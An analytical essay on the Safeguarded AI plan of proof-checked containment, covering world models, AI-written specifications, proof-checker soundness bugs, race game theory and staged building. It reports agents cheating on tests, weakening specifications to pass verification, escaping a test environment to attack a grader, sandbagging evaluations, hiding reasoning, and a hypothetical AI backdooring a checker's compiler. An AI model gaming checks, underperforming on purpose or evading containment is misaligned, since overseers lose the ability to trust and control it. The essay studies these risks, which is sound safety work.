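The battery's world model lists the possible emergency calls without giving them probabilities. Suppose the modelers had instead consulted ten years of records and found that the operator had never called in the hour before midnight. If they had to choose one number, they might put the chance of a call in that hour at one in ten million per night. That is about 0.004% per year, below the specification's limit of 0.01%. The AI could then prove that selling the emergency reserve at eleven every night and buying it back at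 midnight meets the specification. But 3,650 nights without a call cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance as high as one in 1,200 per night. If that were the real figure, the battery would have about a 26% chance each year of receiving a call it could not answer.

With imprecise probability, the model contains a set of distributions, C, and the design has to meet the specification under all of them:

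lowest value of P(safe), over every distribution P in C, ≥ 0.9999

Here C would include every nightly chance from 0 to 1/1,200. The midnight sale fails at the upper end of that range, so the design has to keep its reserve. When people know nothing about the odds, C can include every chance from 0 to 1, which has the same effect as listing the calls without probabilities.

Dalrymple's sets are convex, meaning that a set containing two distributions also contains every mixture of them. He acknowledged that this definition can look arbitrary, but argued that researchers in several fields had arrived at equivalent mathematics for different reasons. Joe Halpern, for example, wanted a theory of decisions for when experts disagree about the odds, while Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for the theory of idealised agents. Dalrymple hoped to have the theory worked out in about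 a year and an implementation two years after that.

Caution reduces earnings because the battery must always hold a reserve. If C also allowed for the grid connection to fail at any moment, no controller could be guaranteed to answer every call, so no design would leave the box.

A set of distributions also covers only the events that the model lists. In the battery's model, calls are always at least two hours apart. If a new operator called twice within two hours, the first call could take the charge from 30 to 10 MWh, and the second would require another 20 MWh. The battery would be unprepared for the second call no matter what range of odds the model used for the first.

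### Tests of AI-written specifications

Researchers have mostly tested AI-written specifications on short programs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust. A Verus specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what the program guarantees. Five language models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 tasks, producing 13,716 files, and Verus accepted about half. The researchers then checked 7,081 accepted specifications for emptiness, tried them on sample inputs and outputs, and compared them with reference specifications. Only 42.3% passed all three tests.

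One of the accepted specifications was for a program that finds the shortest list in a collection. It required the answer to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed the answer [9].

The 42.3% figure makes the specifications look somewhat worse than they were. More than half of those that failed a test did so only because Verus could not prove they matched the reference, and a failed proof does not show that they differ from it. Still, there was firmer evidence of a defect in about a quarter of the accepted specifications, usually a concrete case they got wrong. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4, were also well behind the best models of 2026.

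A high acceptance rate can be a sign of weak specifications. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two automated workflows, and Verus accepted 77.0% of the files from AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus postconditions were true whatever the program did, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. Dalrymple therefore has good reason to keep the contained AI from writing the specification, since an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can pass verification by weakening the specification.

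Newer models write much better specifications, and human-written specifications contain more errors than one might expect. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), AI agents audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. For 13 more problems, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference specification. The agents' own specifications were valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, although this figure rests largely on the agents' judgement.

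Sosso and colleagues also found a weakness in the method of proving that a new specification is equivalent to a trusted one. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are logically equivalent, so the new one passes even though both are useless.

Errors are less common when people and AI work together, but they still occur. *AxDafny* (2026) describes 250 specifications that people prepared with a model's help. When a language model compared them with the original problem statements, it flagged 14 (5.6%) as mismatches that needed fixing.

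Examples can expose many of these mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests consistently revealed weak postconditions, even for some programs that had already passed verification. Wang and colleagues measured what such tests miss by altering correct specifications. The tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions and missed about one in five. With a contained AI, a weakened guarantee is the most worrying kind of error, because it permits designs that the specification was meant to forbid.

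All these programs had a purpose that can be described briefly. The error rate would probably be higher for specifications of power grids or bioreactors, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Lean's kernel is the small core that checks every step of a proof. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) described such bugs as rare. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several within two months.

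On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a different bug in the kernel. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. This account comes from an analysis by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean warned that the kernel bug could be exploited even against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might cheat.

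In September, Lean's developers fixed three more flaws that let it accept a false theorem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the three false proofs. Another worked by overflowing a counter, which required at least 18 GB of free memory. All three needed deliberately constructed input, which an honest mathematician would hardly ever produce but a contained AI might well.

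Flaws outside the kernel can mislead people too. While experimenting with GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of this flaw. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about native_decide, a shortcut that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and known compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements.

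Using several checkers, as Dalrymple suggested, makes an attack harder. The false Collatz proof needed a separate bug in each of the two programs it passed. But checkers can share bugs. The July bug also affected a third checker, lean4lean, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

The checker is still the easiest part of the trusted base to get right. It is small, and every task can use the same one, so each repair protects all later proofs. Developers can also prove a checker correct, as they have for two of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Each new task, however, needs a new specification and a new world model, which can introduce new errors.

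### How often agents cheat

Current models often take advantage of gaps in the checks that people set for them. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios, meaning that they exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures:

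| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that cheating often starts during training. If developers reward a model whenever its work passes some test, the model may find a way to pass while leaving the real job undone. Gray Swan adds that low rates of cheating add up because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 opportunities would cheat about eight times.

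The differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal. But the plan for a contained AI assumes that nobody can trust the AI, and a low measured rate might only mean that testers miss some of its cheating. For this reason, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating on cybersecurity tests as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat at the same rate, because they could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

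In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim note that the agents' first target was the program that graded their work, and that most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. A proof checker should be much harder to attack than that grader, but an AI that only wants a good score already has a reason to look for bugs in the checker.

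### How a proof differs from a filter

If people inspect each finished design instead of asking for a proof, they may fail to block some harmful ones. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a neural network can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will find. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under similar assumptions that no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones in every setting.

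A proof checker can be much simpler than a filter, which has to recognise harm in whatever it receives. The AI has to supply the evidence of safety, and the checker rejects every design without it, including many harmless ones. Dalrymple's gatekeeper also removes the need to find a hidden flaw in the large network, because the safety argument holds whatever that network does.

But the proof covers only the harms that people put in the specification. If the specification covers only the charge of one battery, the proof does not rule out a sudden swing in power across fifty batteries. People still need tests and inspection to catch harms they did not specify, and these methods have all the limits of a filter.

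### Is it easier to say what you want?

Dalrymple's claim that stating a goal is much easier than achieving it seems right for a single battery, because the specification takes a few lines while the controller may contain millions of network weights. Sosso and colleagues' results also suggest that AI can help people state simple goals correctly. But Anthropic's experiment with logic bugs is evidence against Dalrymple's claim, since Claude Mythos 5 missed many bugs only when it had to work out for itself what the code should do.

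Older industries give another reason for doubt. Dalrymple acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that aviation and nuclear power had many fatal accidents before they developed their safety practices. Accidents can show engineers what belongs in a specification, but learning that way from an AI that could cause a catastrophe is too dangerous. He therefore limits the plan to well-defined settings, where engineers can reuse existing practices.

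Critics of Dalrymple's plan mostly doubt that anyone can model real settings well enough. One thought it implausible that people could prove a robot factory safe, which they considered about the least a useful plan should manage. Another asked how the plan would guarantee even that a screen always shows which program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen through an undiscovered software flaw, so the model would have to include every such flaw, or people would have to prove that the computer had none.

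A third critic suggested that AI-generated propaganda could leave people unable to think clearly. A specification that ruled this out would have to define the difference between a sound argument and a manipulative one, which philosophers have not managed to do.

Dalrymple's answer is to specify the absence of particular harms instead of everything people value. For example, someone can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding music. He also argues that a model too imprecise to support a proof would make the plan useless but not dangerous, because no design would leave the box.

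This reply works if the model accounts for what its authors don't know, but not if the model is precise and wrong. The battery equation without losses still supports a proof, and the resulting design leaves the box. The critics' doubts are therefore most serious in settings like the robot factory, where people are likely to be wrong about something without realising it.

### Who closes the gaps

The plan is partly circular, because people and weaker AI systems have to finish the specification before the contained AI starts work. People want the contained AI because it can find designs they would never think of, but some of those designs may exploit loopholes they never thought of either. The specification must have no important loopholes, because the AI needs only one.

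Dalrymple's proposal to have several people sign off each small part of the model would remove most errors, but perhaps not all. Suppose a model of the national grid has 10,000 parts and 560 of them are faulty, which is the 5.6% rate that the review in *AxDafny* found. If each of three reviewers independently misses one fault in five, four or five faults would remain. More would remain if the reviewers have similar training and tend to miss the same things. Someone who reviews one part at a time may also overlook a problem in how the parts work together, such as fifty batteries that all switch at once.

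The language models that search for permitted but distressing outcomes can look at the whole system, but they can search only among events that the world model represents. If the world model leaves out the voltage of the local power lines, no search will find a design that makes the voltage collapse. The operators could also ask a copy of the contained AI to look for loopholes. Any it reported would be useful, but it might withhold some, so a report of no loopholes would not be evidence that none existed.

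Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Her programme is looking for tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She also wants monitors that check, while an agent is running, whether new observations still fit the world model. On the battery, such a monitor could detect that delivering 20 MWh had used 21, and engineers could correct the model before the charge neared the floor. It might not warn them before the first time fifty batteries switched together.

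The people who write the specification don't have to be cleverer than the AI if they have room to be cautious. If they are sure that the battery loses at most 15%, they can require a proof that holds for every loss from zero to 15%. The battery then has to keep about 33.5 MWh in reserve instead of 30. As long as the true loss is within that range, no AI, however intelligent, can exploit their uncertainty about it.

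This works only for things that the specification's writers know they are unsure about. A more capable AI is more likely to notice what they left out, so how capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on how obvious the omissions are. Engineers have enough experience to leave little that matters out of a specification for a single battery, so an AI might have to be far more capable than they are to find a harmful loophole. For a national grid, it might need to be only slightly more capable than the people who wrote the specification.

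## Whether the permitted answers are useful enough

Every limit on a contained AI also reduces what its operators can get from it. They cannot talk to it or read its explanations, and they get a design only if they can state exactly what the design must do. Some critics think that limits strict enough to make the AI safe would stop it from producing anything useful. People would then still be in danger, because other developers would go on building AI without the limits.

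### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky presented this objection as a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an oracle that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that it would help. Bob points out that a genie, an AI that carries out commands in the world, could build its own technology and protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle couldn't do either, so he thinks it is worth building only if it is much safer or much easier to build than a genie. He sees no gain in asking the oracle to write the code for a genie, because that is no easier to do safely than building the genie directly.

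Alice responds to Bob's worries by tightening the limits. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people. She also limits its answers to a few bits and releases them at fixed times. She would ask it which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that the AI might coordinate with future AIs, so its choice of policy could steer people towards building a hostile one.

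Alice finally proposes a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof from those axioms. A verifier checks the proof and reports only a 1 or a 0, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this system might be safe but thinks it is now useless.

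When Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob, speaking as a MIRI researcher, answers that most of the work at MIRI is thinking up theorems, not proving them. He says the researchers have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they needed without also knowing whether it was true, and never for more than about a week. He concludes that if they had always had the oracle, their own field would be ahead by a week or a month, while some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead.

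Alice then offers to let the AI suggest the theorems. It might outline a framework for building an AI and prove something about it. That would help with the hard part, but Bob fears that the framework would contain a trick that lets the AI take over. The proof would not rule this out, because the theorem could be true and the framework still dangerous. The AI would also have far more free bits. If it wrote a 2,000-character outline and could choose between two acceptable versions once every 20 characters, it would control 100 bits, compared with at most one when people choose the theorem.

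Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, the dialogue's own example, and the Lean community certified the proof in November 2026. This shows that AI can help settle the kind of question Alice had in mind. It also gives Bob some support, since the proof did nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

The proof is weaker evidence about whether AI can think up theorems. Claude and Alpöge needed many intermediate results, so AI can help invent theorems that serve a fixed goal. But Bernhard Riemann had already set that goal, so the proof doesn't test whether AI can decide which theorems about AI would be worth proving. Mathematicians also got more than Alice's oracle would have given them, because they can study the proof and reuse its methods.

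Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet described a plan that would save the world if only people knew which theorems were provable, and that MIRI would make a provability oracle a priority if someone did.

### Pivotal acts

Bob is asking for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. The term originally covered any event that would make a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later. Researchers now use it for a good event that decisively settles the outcome or drastically improves the odds. The definition is deliberately narrow, because people could argue that almost any worthwhile project helps a little. Raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51%, for example, would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

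One of Yudkowsky's examples is a genie that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would get almost two centuries to work on making AI safe for every week that rival developers had. In his 2022 list for MIRI, his example is burning all the world's GPUs. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks it would take only slightly more power than an AI would need to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world.

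Another claim in the list bears directly on Dalrymple's plan: no AI output is both checkable by people and enough to save the world. Yudkowsky argues that if people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they would not need the AI, so the act must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, even if it is only that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. People then cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything those actions will do. If they could fully understand an AI's plans in advance, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

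A proof checker weakens this argument, because people no longer have to follow the plan themselves. An AI can also outperform people without knowing any facts that they don't. Engineers may know every rule that governs a set of batteries and still be unable to find the best schedule, because there are too many possible schedules to try. For such a problem, an AI's answer can be better than any that people could find and still be checkable.

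But the proof is only as reliable as the world model, and a pivotal act would need an enormous one. For a plan to burn all GPUs, the model would have to cover every data centre, army and government that might react. Nobody knows how to write that model, so Yudkowsky's claim remains strong for acts on this scale, even though it fails for batteries.

Another critic rejected the claim, arguing from experience that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. When a reader asked for five or ten examples, the critic named some fields but admitted to having worked in only a few. Even if the critic is right, researchers usually check an invention partly by trying it out, as when they test a drug on a few patients, and they cannot safely do that with a plan whose failure would kill everyone.

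The idea of a single decisive act may also be too narrow. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves more room for different kinds of protection against hostile AI. Many small protections could then add up. If fifty projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, they would together remove almost two thirds of the original risk, although none of them would be pivotal. This assumes that a hostile AI could not get around them, for example by attacking the water supply when the projects protect only power stations.

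### Designs that people could request

A reply to Yudkowsky's list, also from 2022, tries to make the oracle more useful by asking for designs as well as theorems. People would specify a design mathematically and recover it through a series of yes-or-no questions, with an interactive proof for every answer. The reply's author considered four kinds of request:

| Request | Would it work? | Would it be pivotal? |
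|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and hardware that meet a specification, software flaws, broken ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Better components for AI systems | Probably | No |
| AI systems that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |
| Molecular machines | Unclear | Clearly |

The author was most confident about the requests that would change the least. Released models can now do much of what the first row describes, so developers no longer need a contained superintelligence for it. The author also warned that these abilities could make their owner very rich and powerful, and that news of them would probably attract more investment in AI.

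For molecular machines, the hope is that chemistry follows mathematical laws, so people might be able to specify what a machine must do and how to make it. The author did not feel qualified to judge how hard that would be. The specification would also have to exclude every serious harm the machine could cause, which is much harder than describing its function.

The third row is perhaps the most interesting. AI companies train neural networks because small adjustments can improve them, but a contained AI could search through other kinds of program. People could require the winning program to be simple or made of separate parts, in the hope of understanding how it works. The AI would have no say in which program won, but the program might still be dangerous, as any program can be when people select it only for its score. The request is therefore safe only if people can define "understandable"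 well enough for the checker to test it.

### Economic value and resilience

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis relies on many valuable systems instead of one decisive request. He wanted to demonstrate AI by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in total. His candidate fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone channels.

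He looked for problems that scientists already understand and can measure, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. Each problem should also have an existing controller to compare with the new one. Answers are most likely to be both superhuman and checkable under these conditions. The conditions exclude problems that need a scientific discovery first, such as a disease whose cause nobody knows.

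He also wanted fields where people don't yet trust AI enough to use it. In those fields, strict limits can make an answer more useful. A grid operator might refuse an excellent controller that nobody can vouch for, but accept a slightly worse one that comes with a proof. Critics who compare a contained AI with an unrestricted one tend to overlook this because they assume people would use the unrestricted one.

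Medicine supply is one of the fields ARIA has explored. According to ARIA, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies on systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

Dalrymple's other aim was resilience, which means making society harder for a hostile AI to damage. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, his leading example was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect these connections against AIs that the systems' owners have never seen. It would reduce the harm such an AI could do, though it would not stop anyone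 from building one.

### A model of cooperation

Dalrymple also hoped that verified systems would give rivals a reason to stop racing. The rivals would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems had made the world safe enough to release unconstrained AI. He argued that such an agreement could hold if the world became safe enough in less than 15 years and the verified systems meanwhile yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value.

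ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives the game-theoretic model behind these figures. Two rivals each make a single choice between this safe path and racing. A side that wins the race with an unconstrained AI scores 1 if there is no catastrophic accident, and the loser scores 0.1. Both score 0 if there is an accident. The chance of an accident is 50% with an unconstrained AI and 0.6% on the safe path. If only one side races, it wins 95% of the time, and if the safe side wins, it shares nearly all the benefits.

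The safe path is worth less than 1 because people have to wait. In ARIA's main example, they wait ten years, during which verified systems yield 16.9% of unconstrained AI's value. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, those ten years account for about 40.5% of all future value. The safe path is therefore worth 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. These are the resulting scores for one side:

| This side's choice | The other side takes the safe path | The other side races |
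|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both sides take the safe path, a side that switches to racing alone lowers its score from 0.66 to 0.51, so neither gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium. Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, because a side that stops alone lowers its score from 0.28 to 0.08. This type of game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With these scores, a side should take the safe path only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same.

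For the safe path to be an equilibrium, it has to be worth at least 0.51 or so. A wait of 13 years meets this condition even if the verified systems earn nothing at all. If they yield 5% of unconstrained AI's value, the limit rises to about 14 years, and if they yield 20%, to about 18. (Dalrymple's 15 years is a rounded figure. With a wait of exactly 15 years, the systems would have to yield about 9%.)

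In the model, the economic value of verified systems therefore matters much less than whether they end the danger on time, which the model assumes they will. Yudkowsky objects that they won't. If they never ended the danger, they would have to yield about 51% of unconstrained AI's value indefinitely to keep rivals from racing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Even 5% of the lower figure is $855 billion a year. If each verified system earned $500 million a year, it would take about 1,700 of them to reach that total.

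### How well the assumptions hold up

The results depend heavily on how dangerous each side thinks racing is and how patient it is. Here is the longest wait at which the safe path is still an equilibrium, if verified systems yield 5% of unconstrained AI's value:

| Assumption | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| ARIA's figures (50% accident risk, 5.33% discount rate) | 14 years |
| 20% accident risk | 4 years |
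| 10% accident risk | 2 years |
| 10% discount rate | 8 years |
| 1% discount rate | 74 years |

ARIA chose the 50% accident risk as the least confident assumption about an event that either happens or doesn't, and did not estimate it from evidence. In the main example, with a ten-year wait, the agreement holds only if both sides put the risk at about 34% or more. A leader who thought the risk was 10% would do better to race, even if certain that the other side would not.

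*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that when both sides perceive very little risk, they may prefer racing to a joint pause, if they would gain more by winning than they would lose if the other side won. The same can happen in ARIA's model. ARIA hoped that a successful programme would persuade people to expect a wait of 13 years and a yield of 6%. With those figures, both sides would still rather race if they put the accident risk below about 3%.

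Abraham and colleagues use a different model, in which exactly one of two identical countries will develop artificial general intelligence. They too find that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. They conclude that incentives will favour racing until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers.

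Both models assume that the two sides agree about the risk, but real governments may not. If one side puts the risk at 50% and the other at 10%, the second will race, and the first will race too if it expects this. An agreement between more than two sides is also harder to sustain. If any one of five rivals can spoil the agreement, each has to be about 89% likely to cooperate for the overall chance of cooperation to reach 57%.

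Verified systems could help countries trust one another. Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to be open, partly so that countries could check proofs that each other's AI systems followed agreed rules. But such a proof covers only the system that a country chooses to show. To rule out a secret project, its rivals would need some other way to find out what its data centres were being used for.

ARIA no longer relies on such an agreement because Ammann judged in May 2026 that timely international consensus had become less likely. She expects the benefits in fields such as grid balancing and clinical trials to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. That would easily repay the programme's cost, but it is far too little to persuade a government or company to give up the race.

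Resilience has the advantage that nobody has to agree to it. A water company can protect itself with a verified firewall even while every AI developer is racing. But this is a much more modest use of verified systems than Dalrymple first had in mind. It also gives developers less reason to seal off their most capable AI, since they can already use released models to verify software.

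## Staged building and builders without goals

A weaker AI that developers already trust could help them write the proofs, checker and specifications for a box that holds a stronger AI. The stronger AI could then help build a better box for a still stronger one. The bootstrapping argument compares an AI's abilities with a fixed set of limits, whereas staged building would strengthen the limits as the AI improves. Another response targets premise 4, that an AI able to defeat its limits may do so. Some researchers want to build AI that can do research but has no goals that an escape would serve.

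### The induction and its conditions

Staged building has the form of a mathematical induction. Let P(n) be the claim that the limits at stage n can contain the AI that runs at stage n. The base case is P(0), and the inductive step is that P(n + 1) follows from P(n).

Released models are the obvious choice for stage 0, because people already talk to them and let them browse the internet. A stage 0 model's work will go into the box for stage 1, so besides causing no catastrophe, either the model has to be honest or people have to be able to find whatever it does wrong. Gray Swan's cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so developers probably should not count on honesty.

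The step holds only if four conditions do:

1. The AI at stage n is capable enough to build the limits for stage n + 1.
2. People can find any serious flaw in its work, including one that it left on purpose.
3. The new limits are strong enough for the next AI, which means that developers must know roughly how capable it will be.
4. Nobody runs the next AI before the new limits are ready.

Proof checking makes the second condition easier to meet, but people still have to judge each new specification and world model.

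Even if every step works, the stages may never reach the goal. Suppose the AI starts at level 40 on the imaginary scale. The first box allows it to rise 10 levels, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, halving each time. The AI approaches level 60 but never reaches it. Balancing a national grid took level 65 in the earlier example, so no number of stages would be enough.

Developers could set out the evidence for each step in a safety case, a structured argument that aviation and nuclear engineers already use. It combines assumptions, each with its own evidence, into one claim at the top, such as a limit on the yearly risk of a death. In a staged plan, that claim would be P(n + 1). Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that he had started working with AISI on what a safety case for his plan would look like.

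Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weak AIs carry over to strong ones. In his 2022 list for MIRI, he accepts that people can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them. But at some stage an error becomes fatal, and people have to get everything important right on that "first critical try". He also expects many problems to stay hidden until then. One such problem is an AI changing its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the median one, about half of the others will first appear later.

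His argument is strongest against a plan to train good values into a weak AI and hope they survive as it becomes more capable, and weaker against a proof about a box, which does not depend on the AI's values. But a stronger AI may be the first one able to exploit a false assumption in the proof, and people might not get another attempt.

### How the risk accumulates

If each of ten stages independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To keep this below 1%, developers would need to reduce the risk at each stage to about 0.1%. Using twenty smaller stages instead of ten helps only if halving the size of a stage cuts its risk by more than half.

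The risk will probably rise with each stage, because each AI is better than the last at finding flaws. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles at every stage. The total risk is then about 3% over the first five stages but about 72% over all ten. A team that had completed five stages without trouble would still face most of the risk.

If an independent check at each stage finds nine flaws in ten, a 2% risk per stage falls to 0.2%, and the risk over ten stages falls from 18% to about 2%. This assumes that developers discard a flawed tool as soon as they find the flaw. A flaw that nobody finds can pass from one stage to the next, as programmers learned from compilers.

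### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. Compilers are programs too, so developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this could go wrong in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that it recognised the program that checks passwords and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change. He then made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and the compiler would still add the secret password, as would every later compiler built with it.

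An AI at stage 2 could do the same to the tool that compiles the proof checker. People could then read every line of the checker's source code without finding the flaw, and an AI at stage 6 could use the flaw to certify anything. The AI at stage 2 would need a reason to help a later AI, but it might expect the later AI to have similar goals.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a remedy in 2005. Testers compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This gives them a second version, which should behave like the suspect one even though its machine code is different. They then use the second version to compile the same source code. If the suspect compiler has no hidden changes and always produces the same output from the same input, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden change like Thompson's would cause a mismatch unless the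 unrelated compiler contained the same change.

Another remedy is to start from a program small enough for a person to read in full. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, showed how to build its compilers and other programs from a 357-byte program, although the process still needs a running operating system.

Proof checking can use both remedies. Metamath has a checker of 300 lines, and Lean proofs can be checked with several independently written checkers. Their independence would mean little if one AI had helped to write them all, so a staged project should keep at least one checker that people wrote before the first stage, along with an old compiler to build it. These remedies protect proof checking but don't fix a gap in the specification, which the next stage can also inherit.

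### Measuring the next AI

To meet the third condition, developers have to know how capable the next AI will be when its box is ready. METR reported in November 2026 that AI's time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a box that takes a year to build may have to hold an AI with ten times the time horizon of the best one available at the start.

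The measurements are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at the current rate.

Some critics think the figures are too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and that models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. If so, the required capability may be further away than the charts suggest. But this criticism applies less to containment, because breaking out of a computer has a clear result, much like METR's tasks.

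A box's designers need an upper limit on what the AI can do, which is harder to get than a lower one. Solving a problem shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. Testers usually find the upper limit by setting tasks so hard that the model fails most of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human results on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would now take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost over a million dollars.

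*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small rise in a score could reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any. Developers could therefore rank the AIs in a staged plan correctly and still not know whether the next step was safe.

### Models that hide their ability

An AI that wants to reach the next stage could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and documents indicating that developers would not deploy a model that scored too well. In some runs, o3 deliberately gave wrong answers and explained why in its written reasoning.

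The researchers caught o3 because it wrote down its plan. AISI tested detection more systematically in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests of behaviour alone failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the hidden ability. But honest models also improved with this training, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

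According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

This method depends on models writing down their reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan has acknowledged that models with stronger initial training can do more reasoning without writing it out. He also noted that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked.

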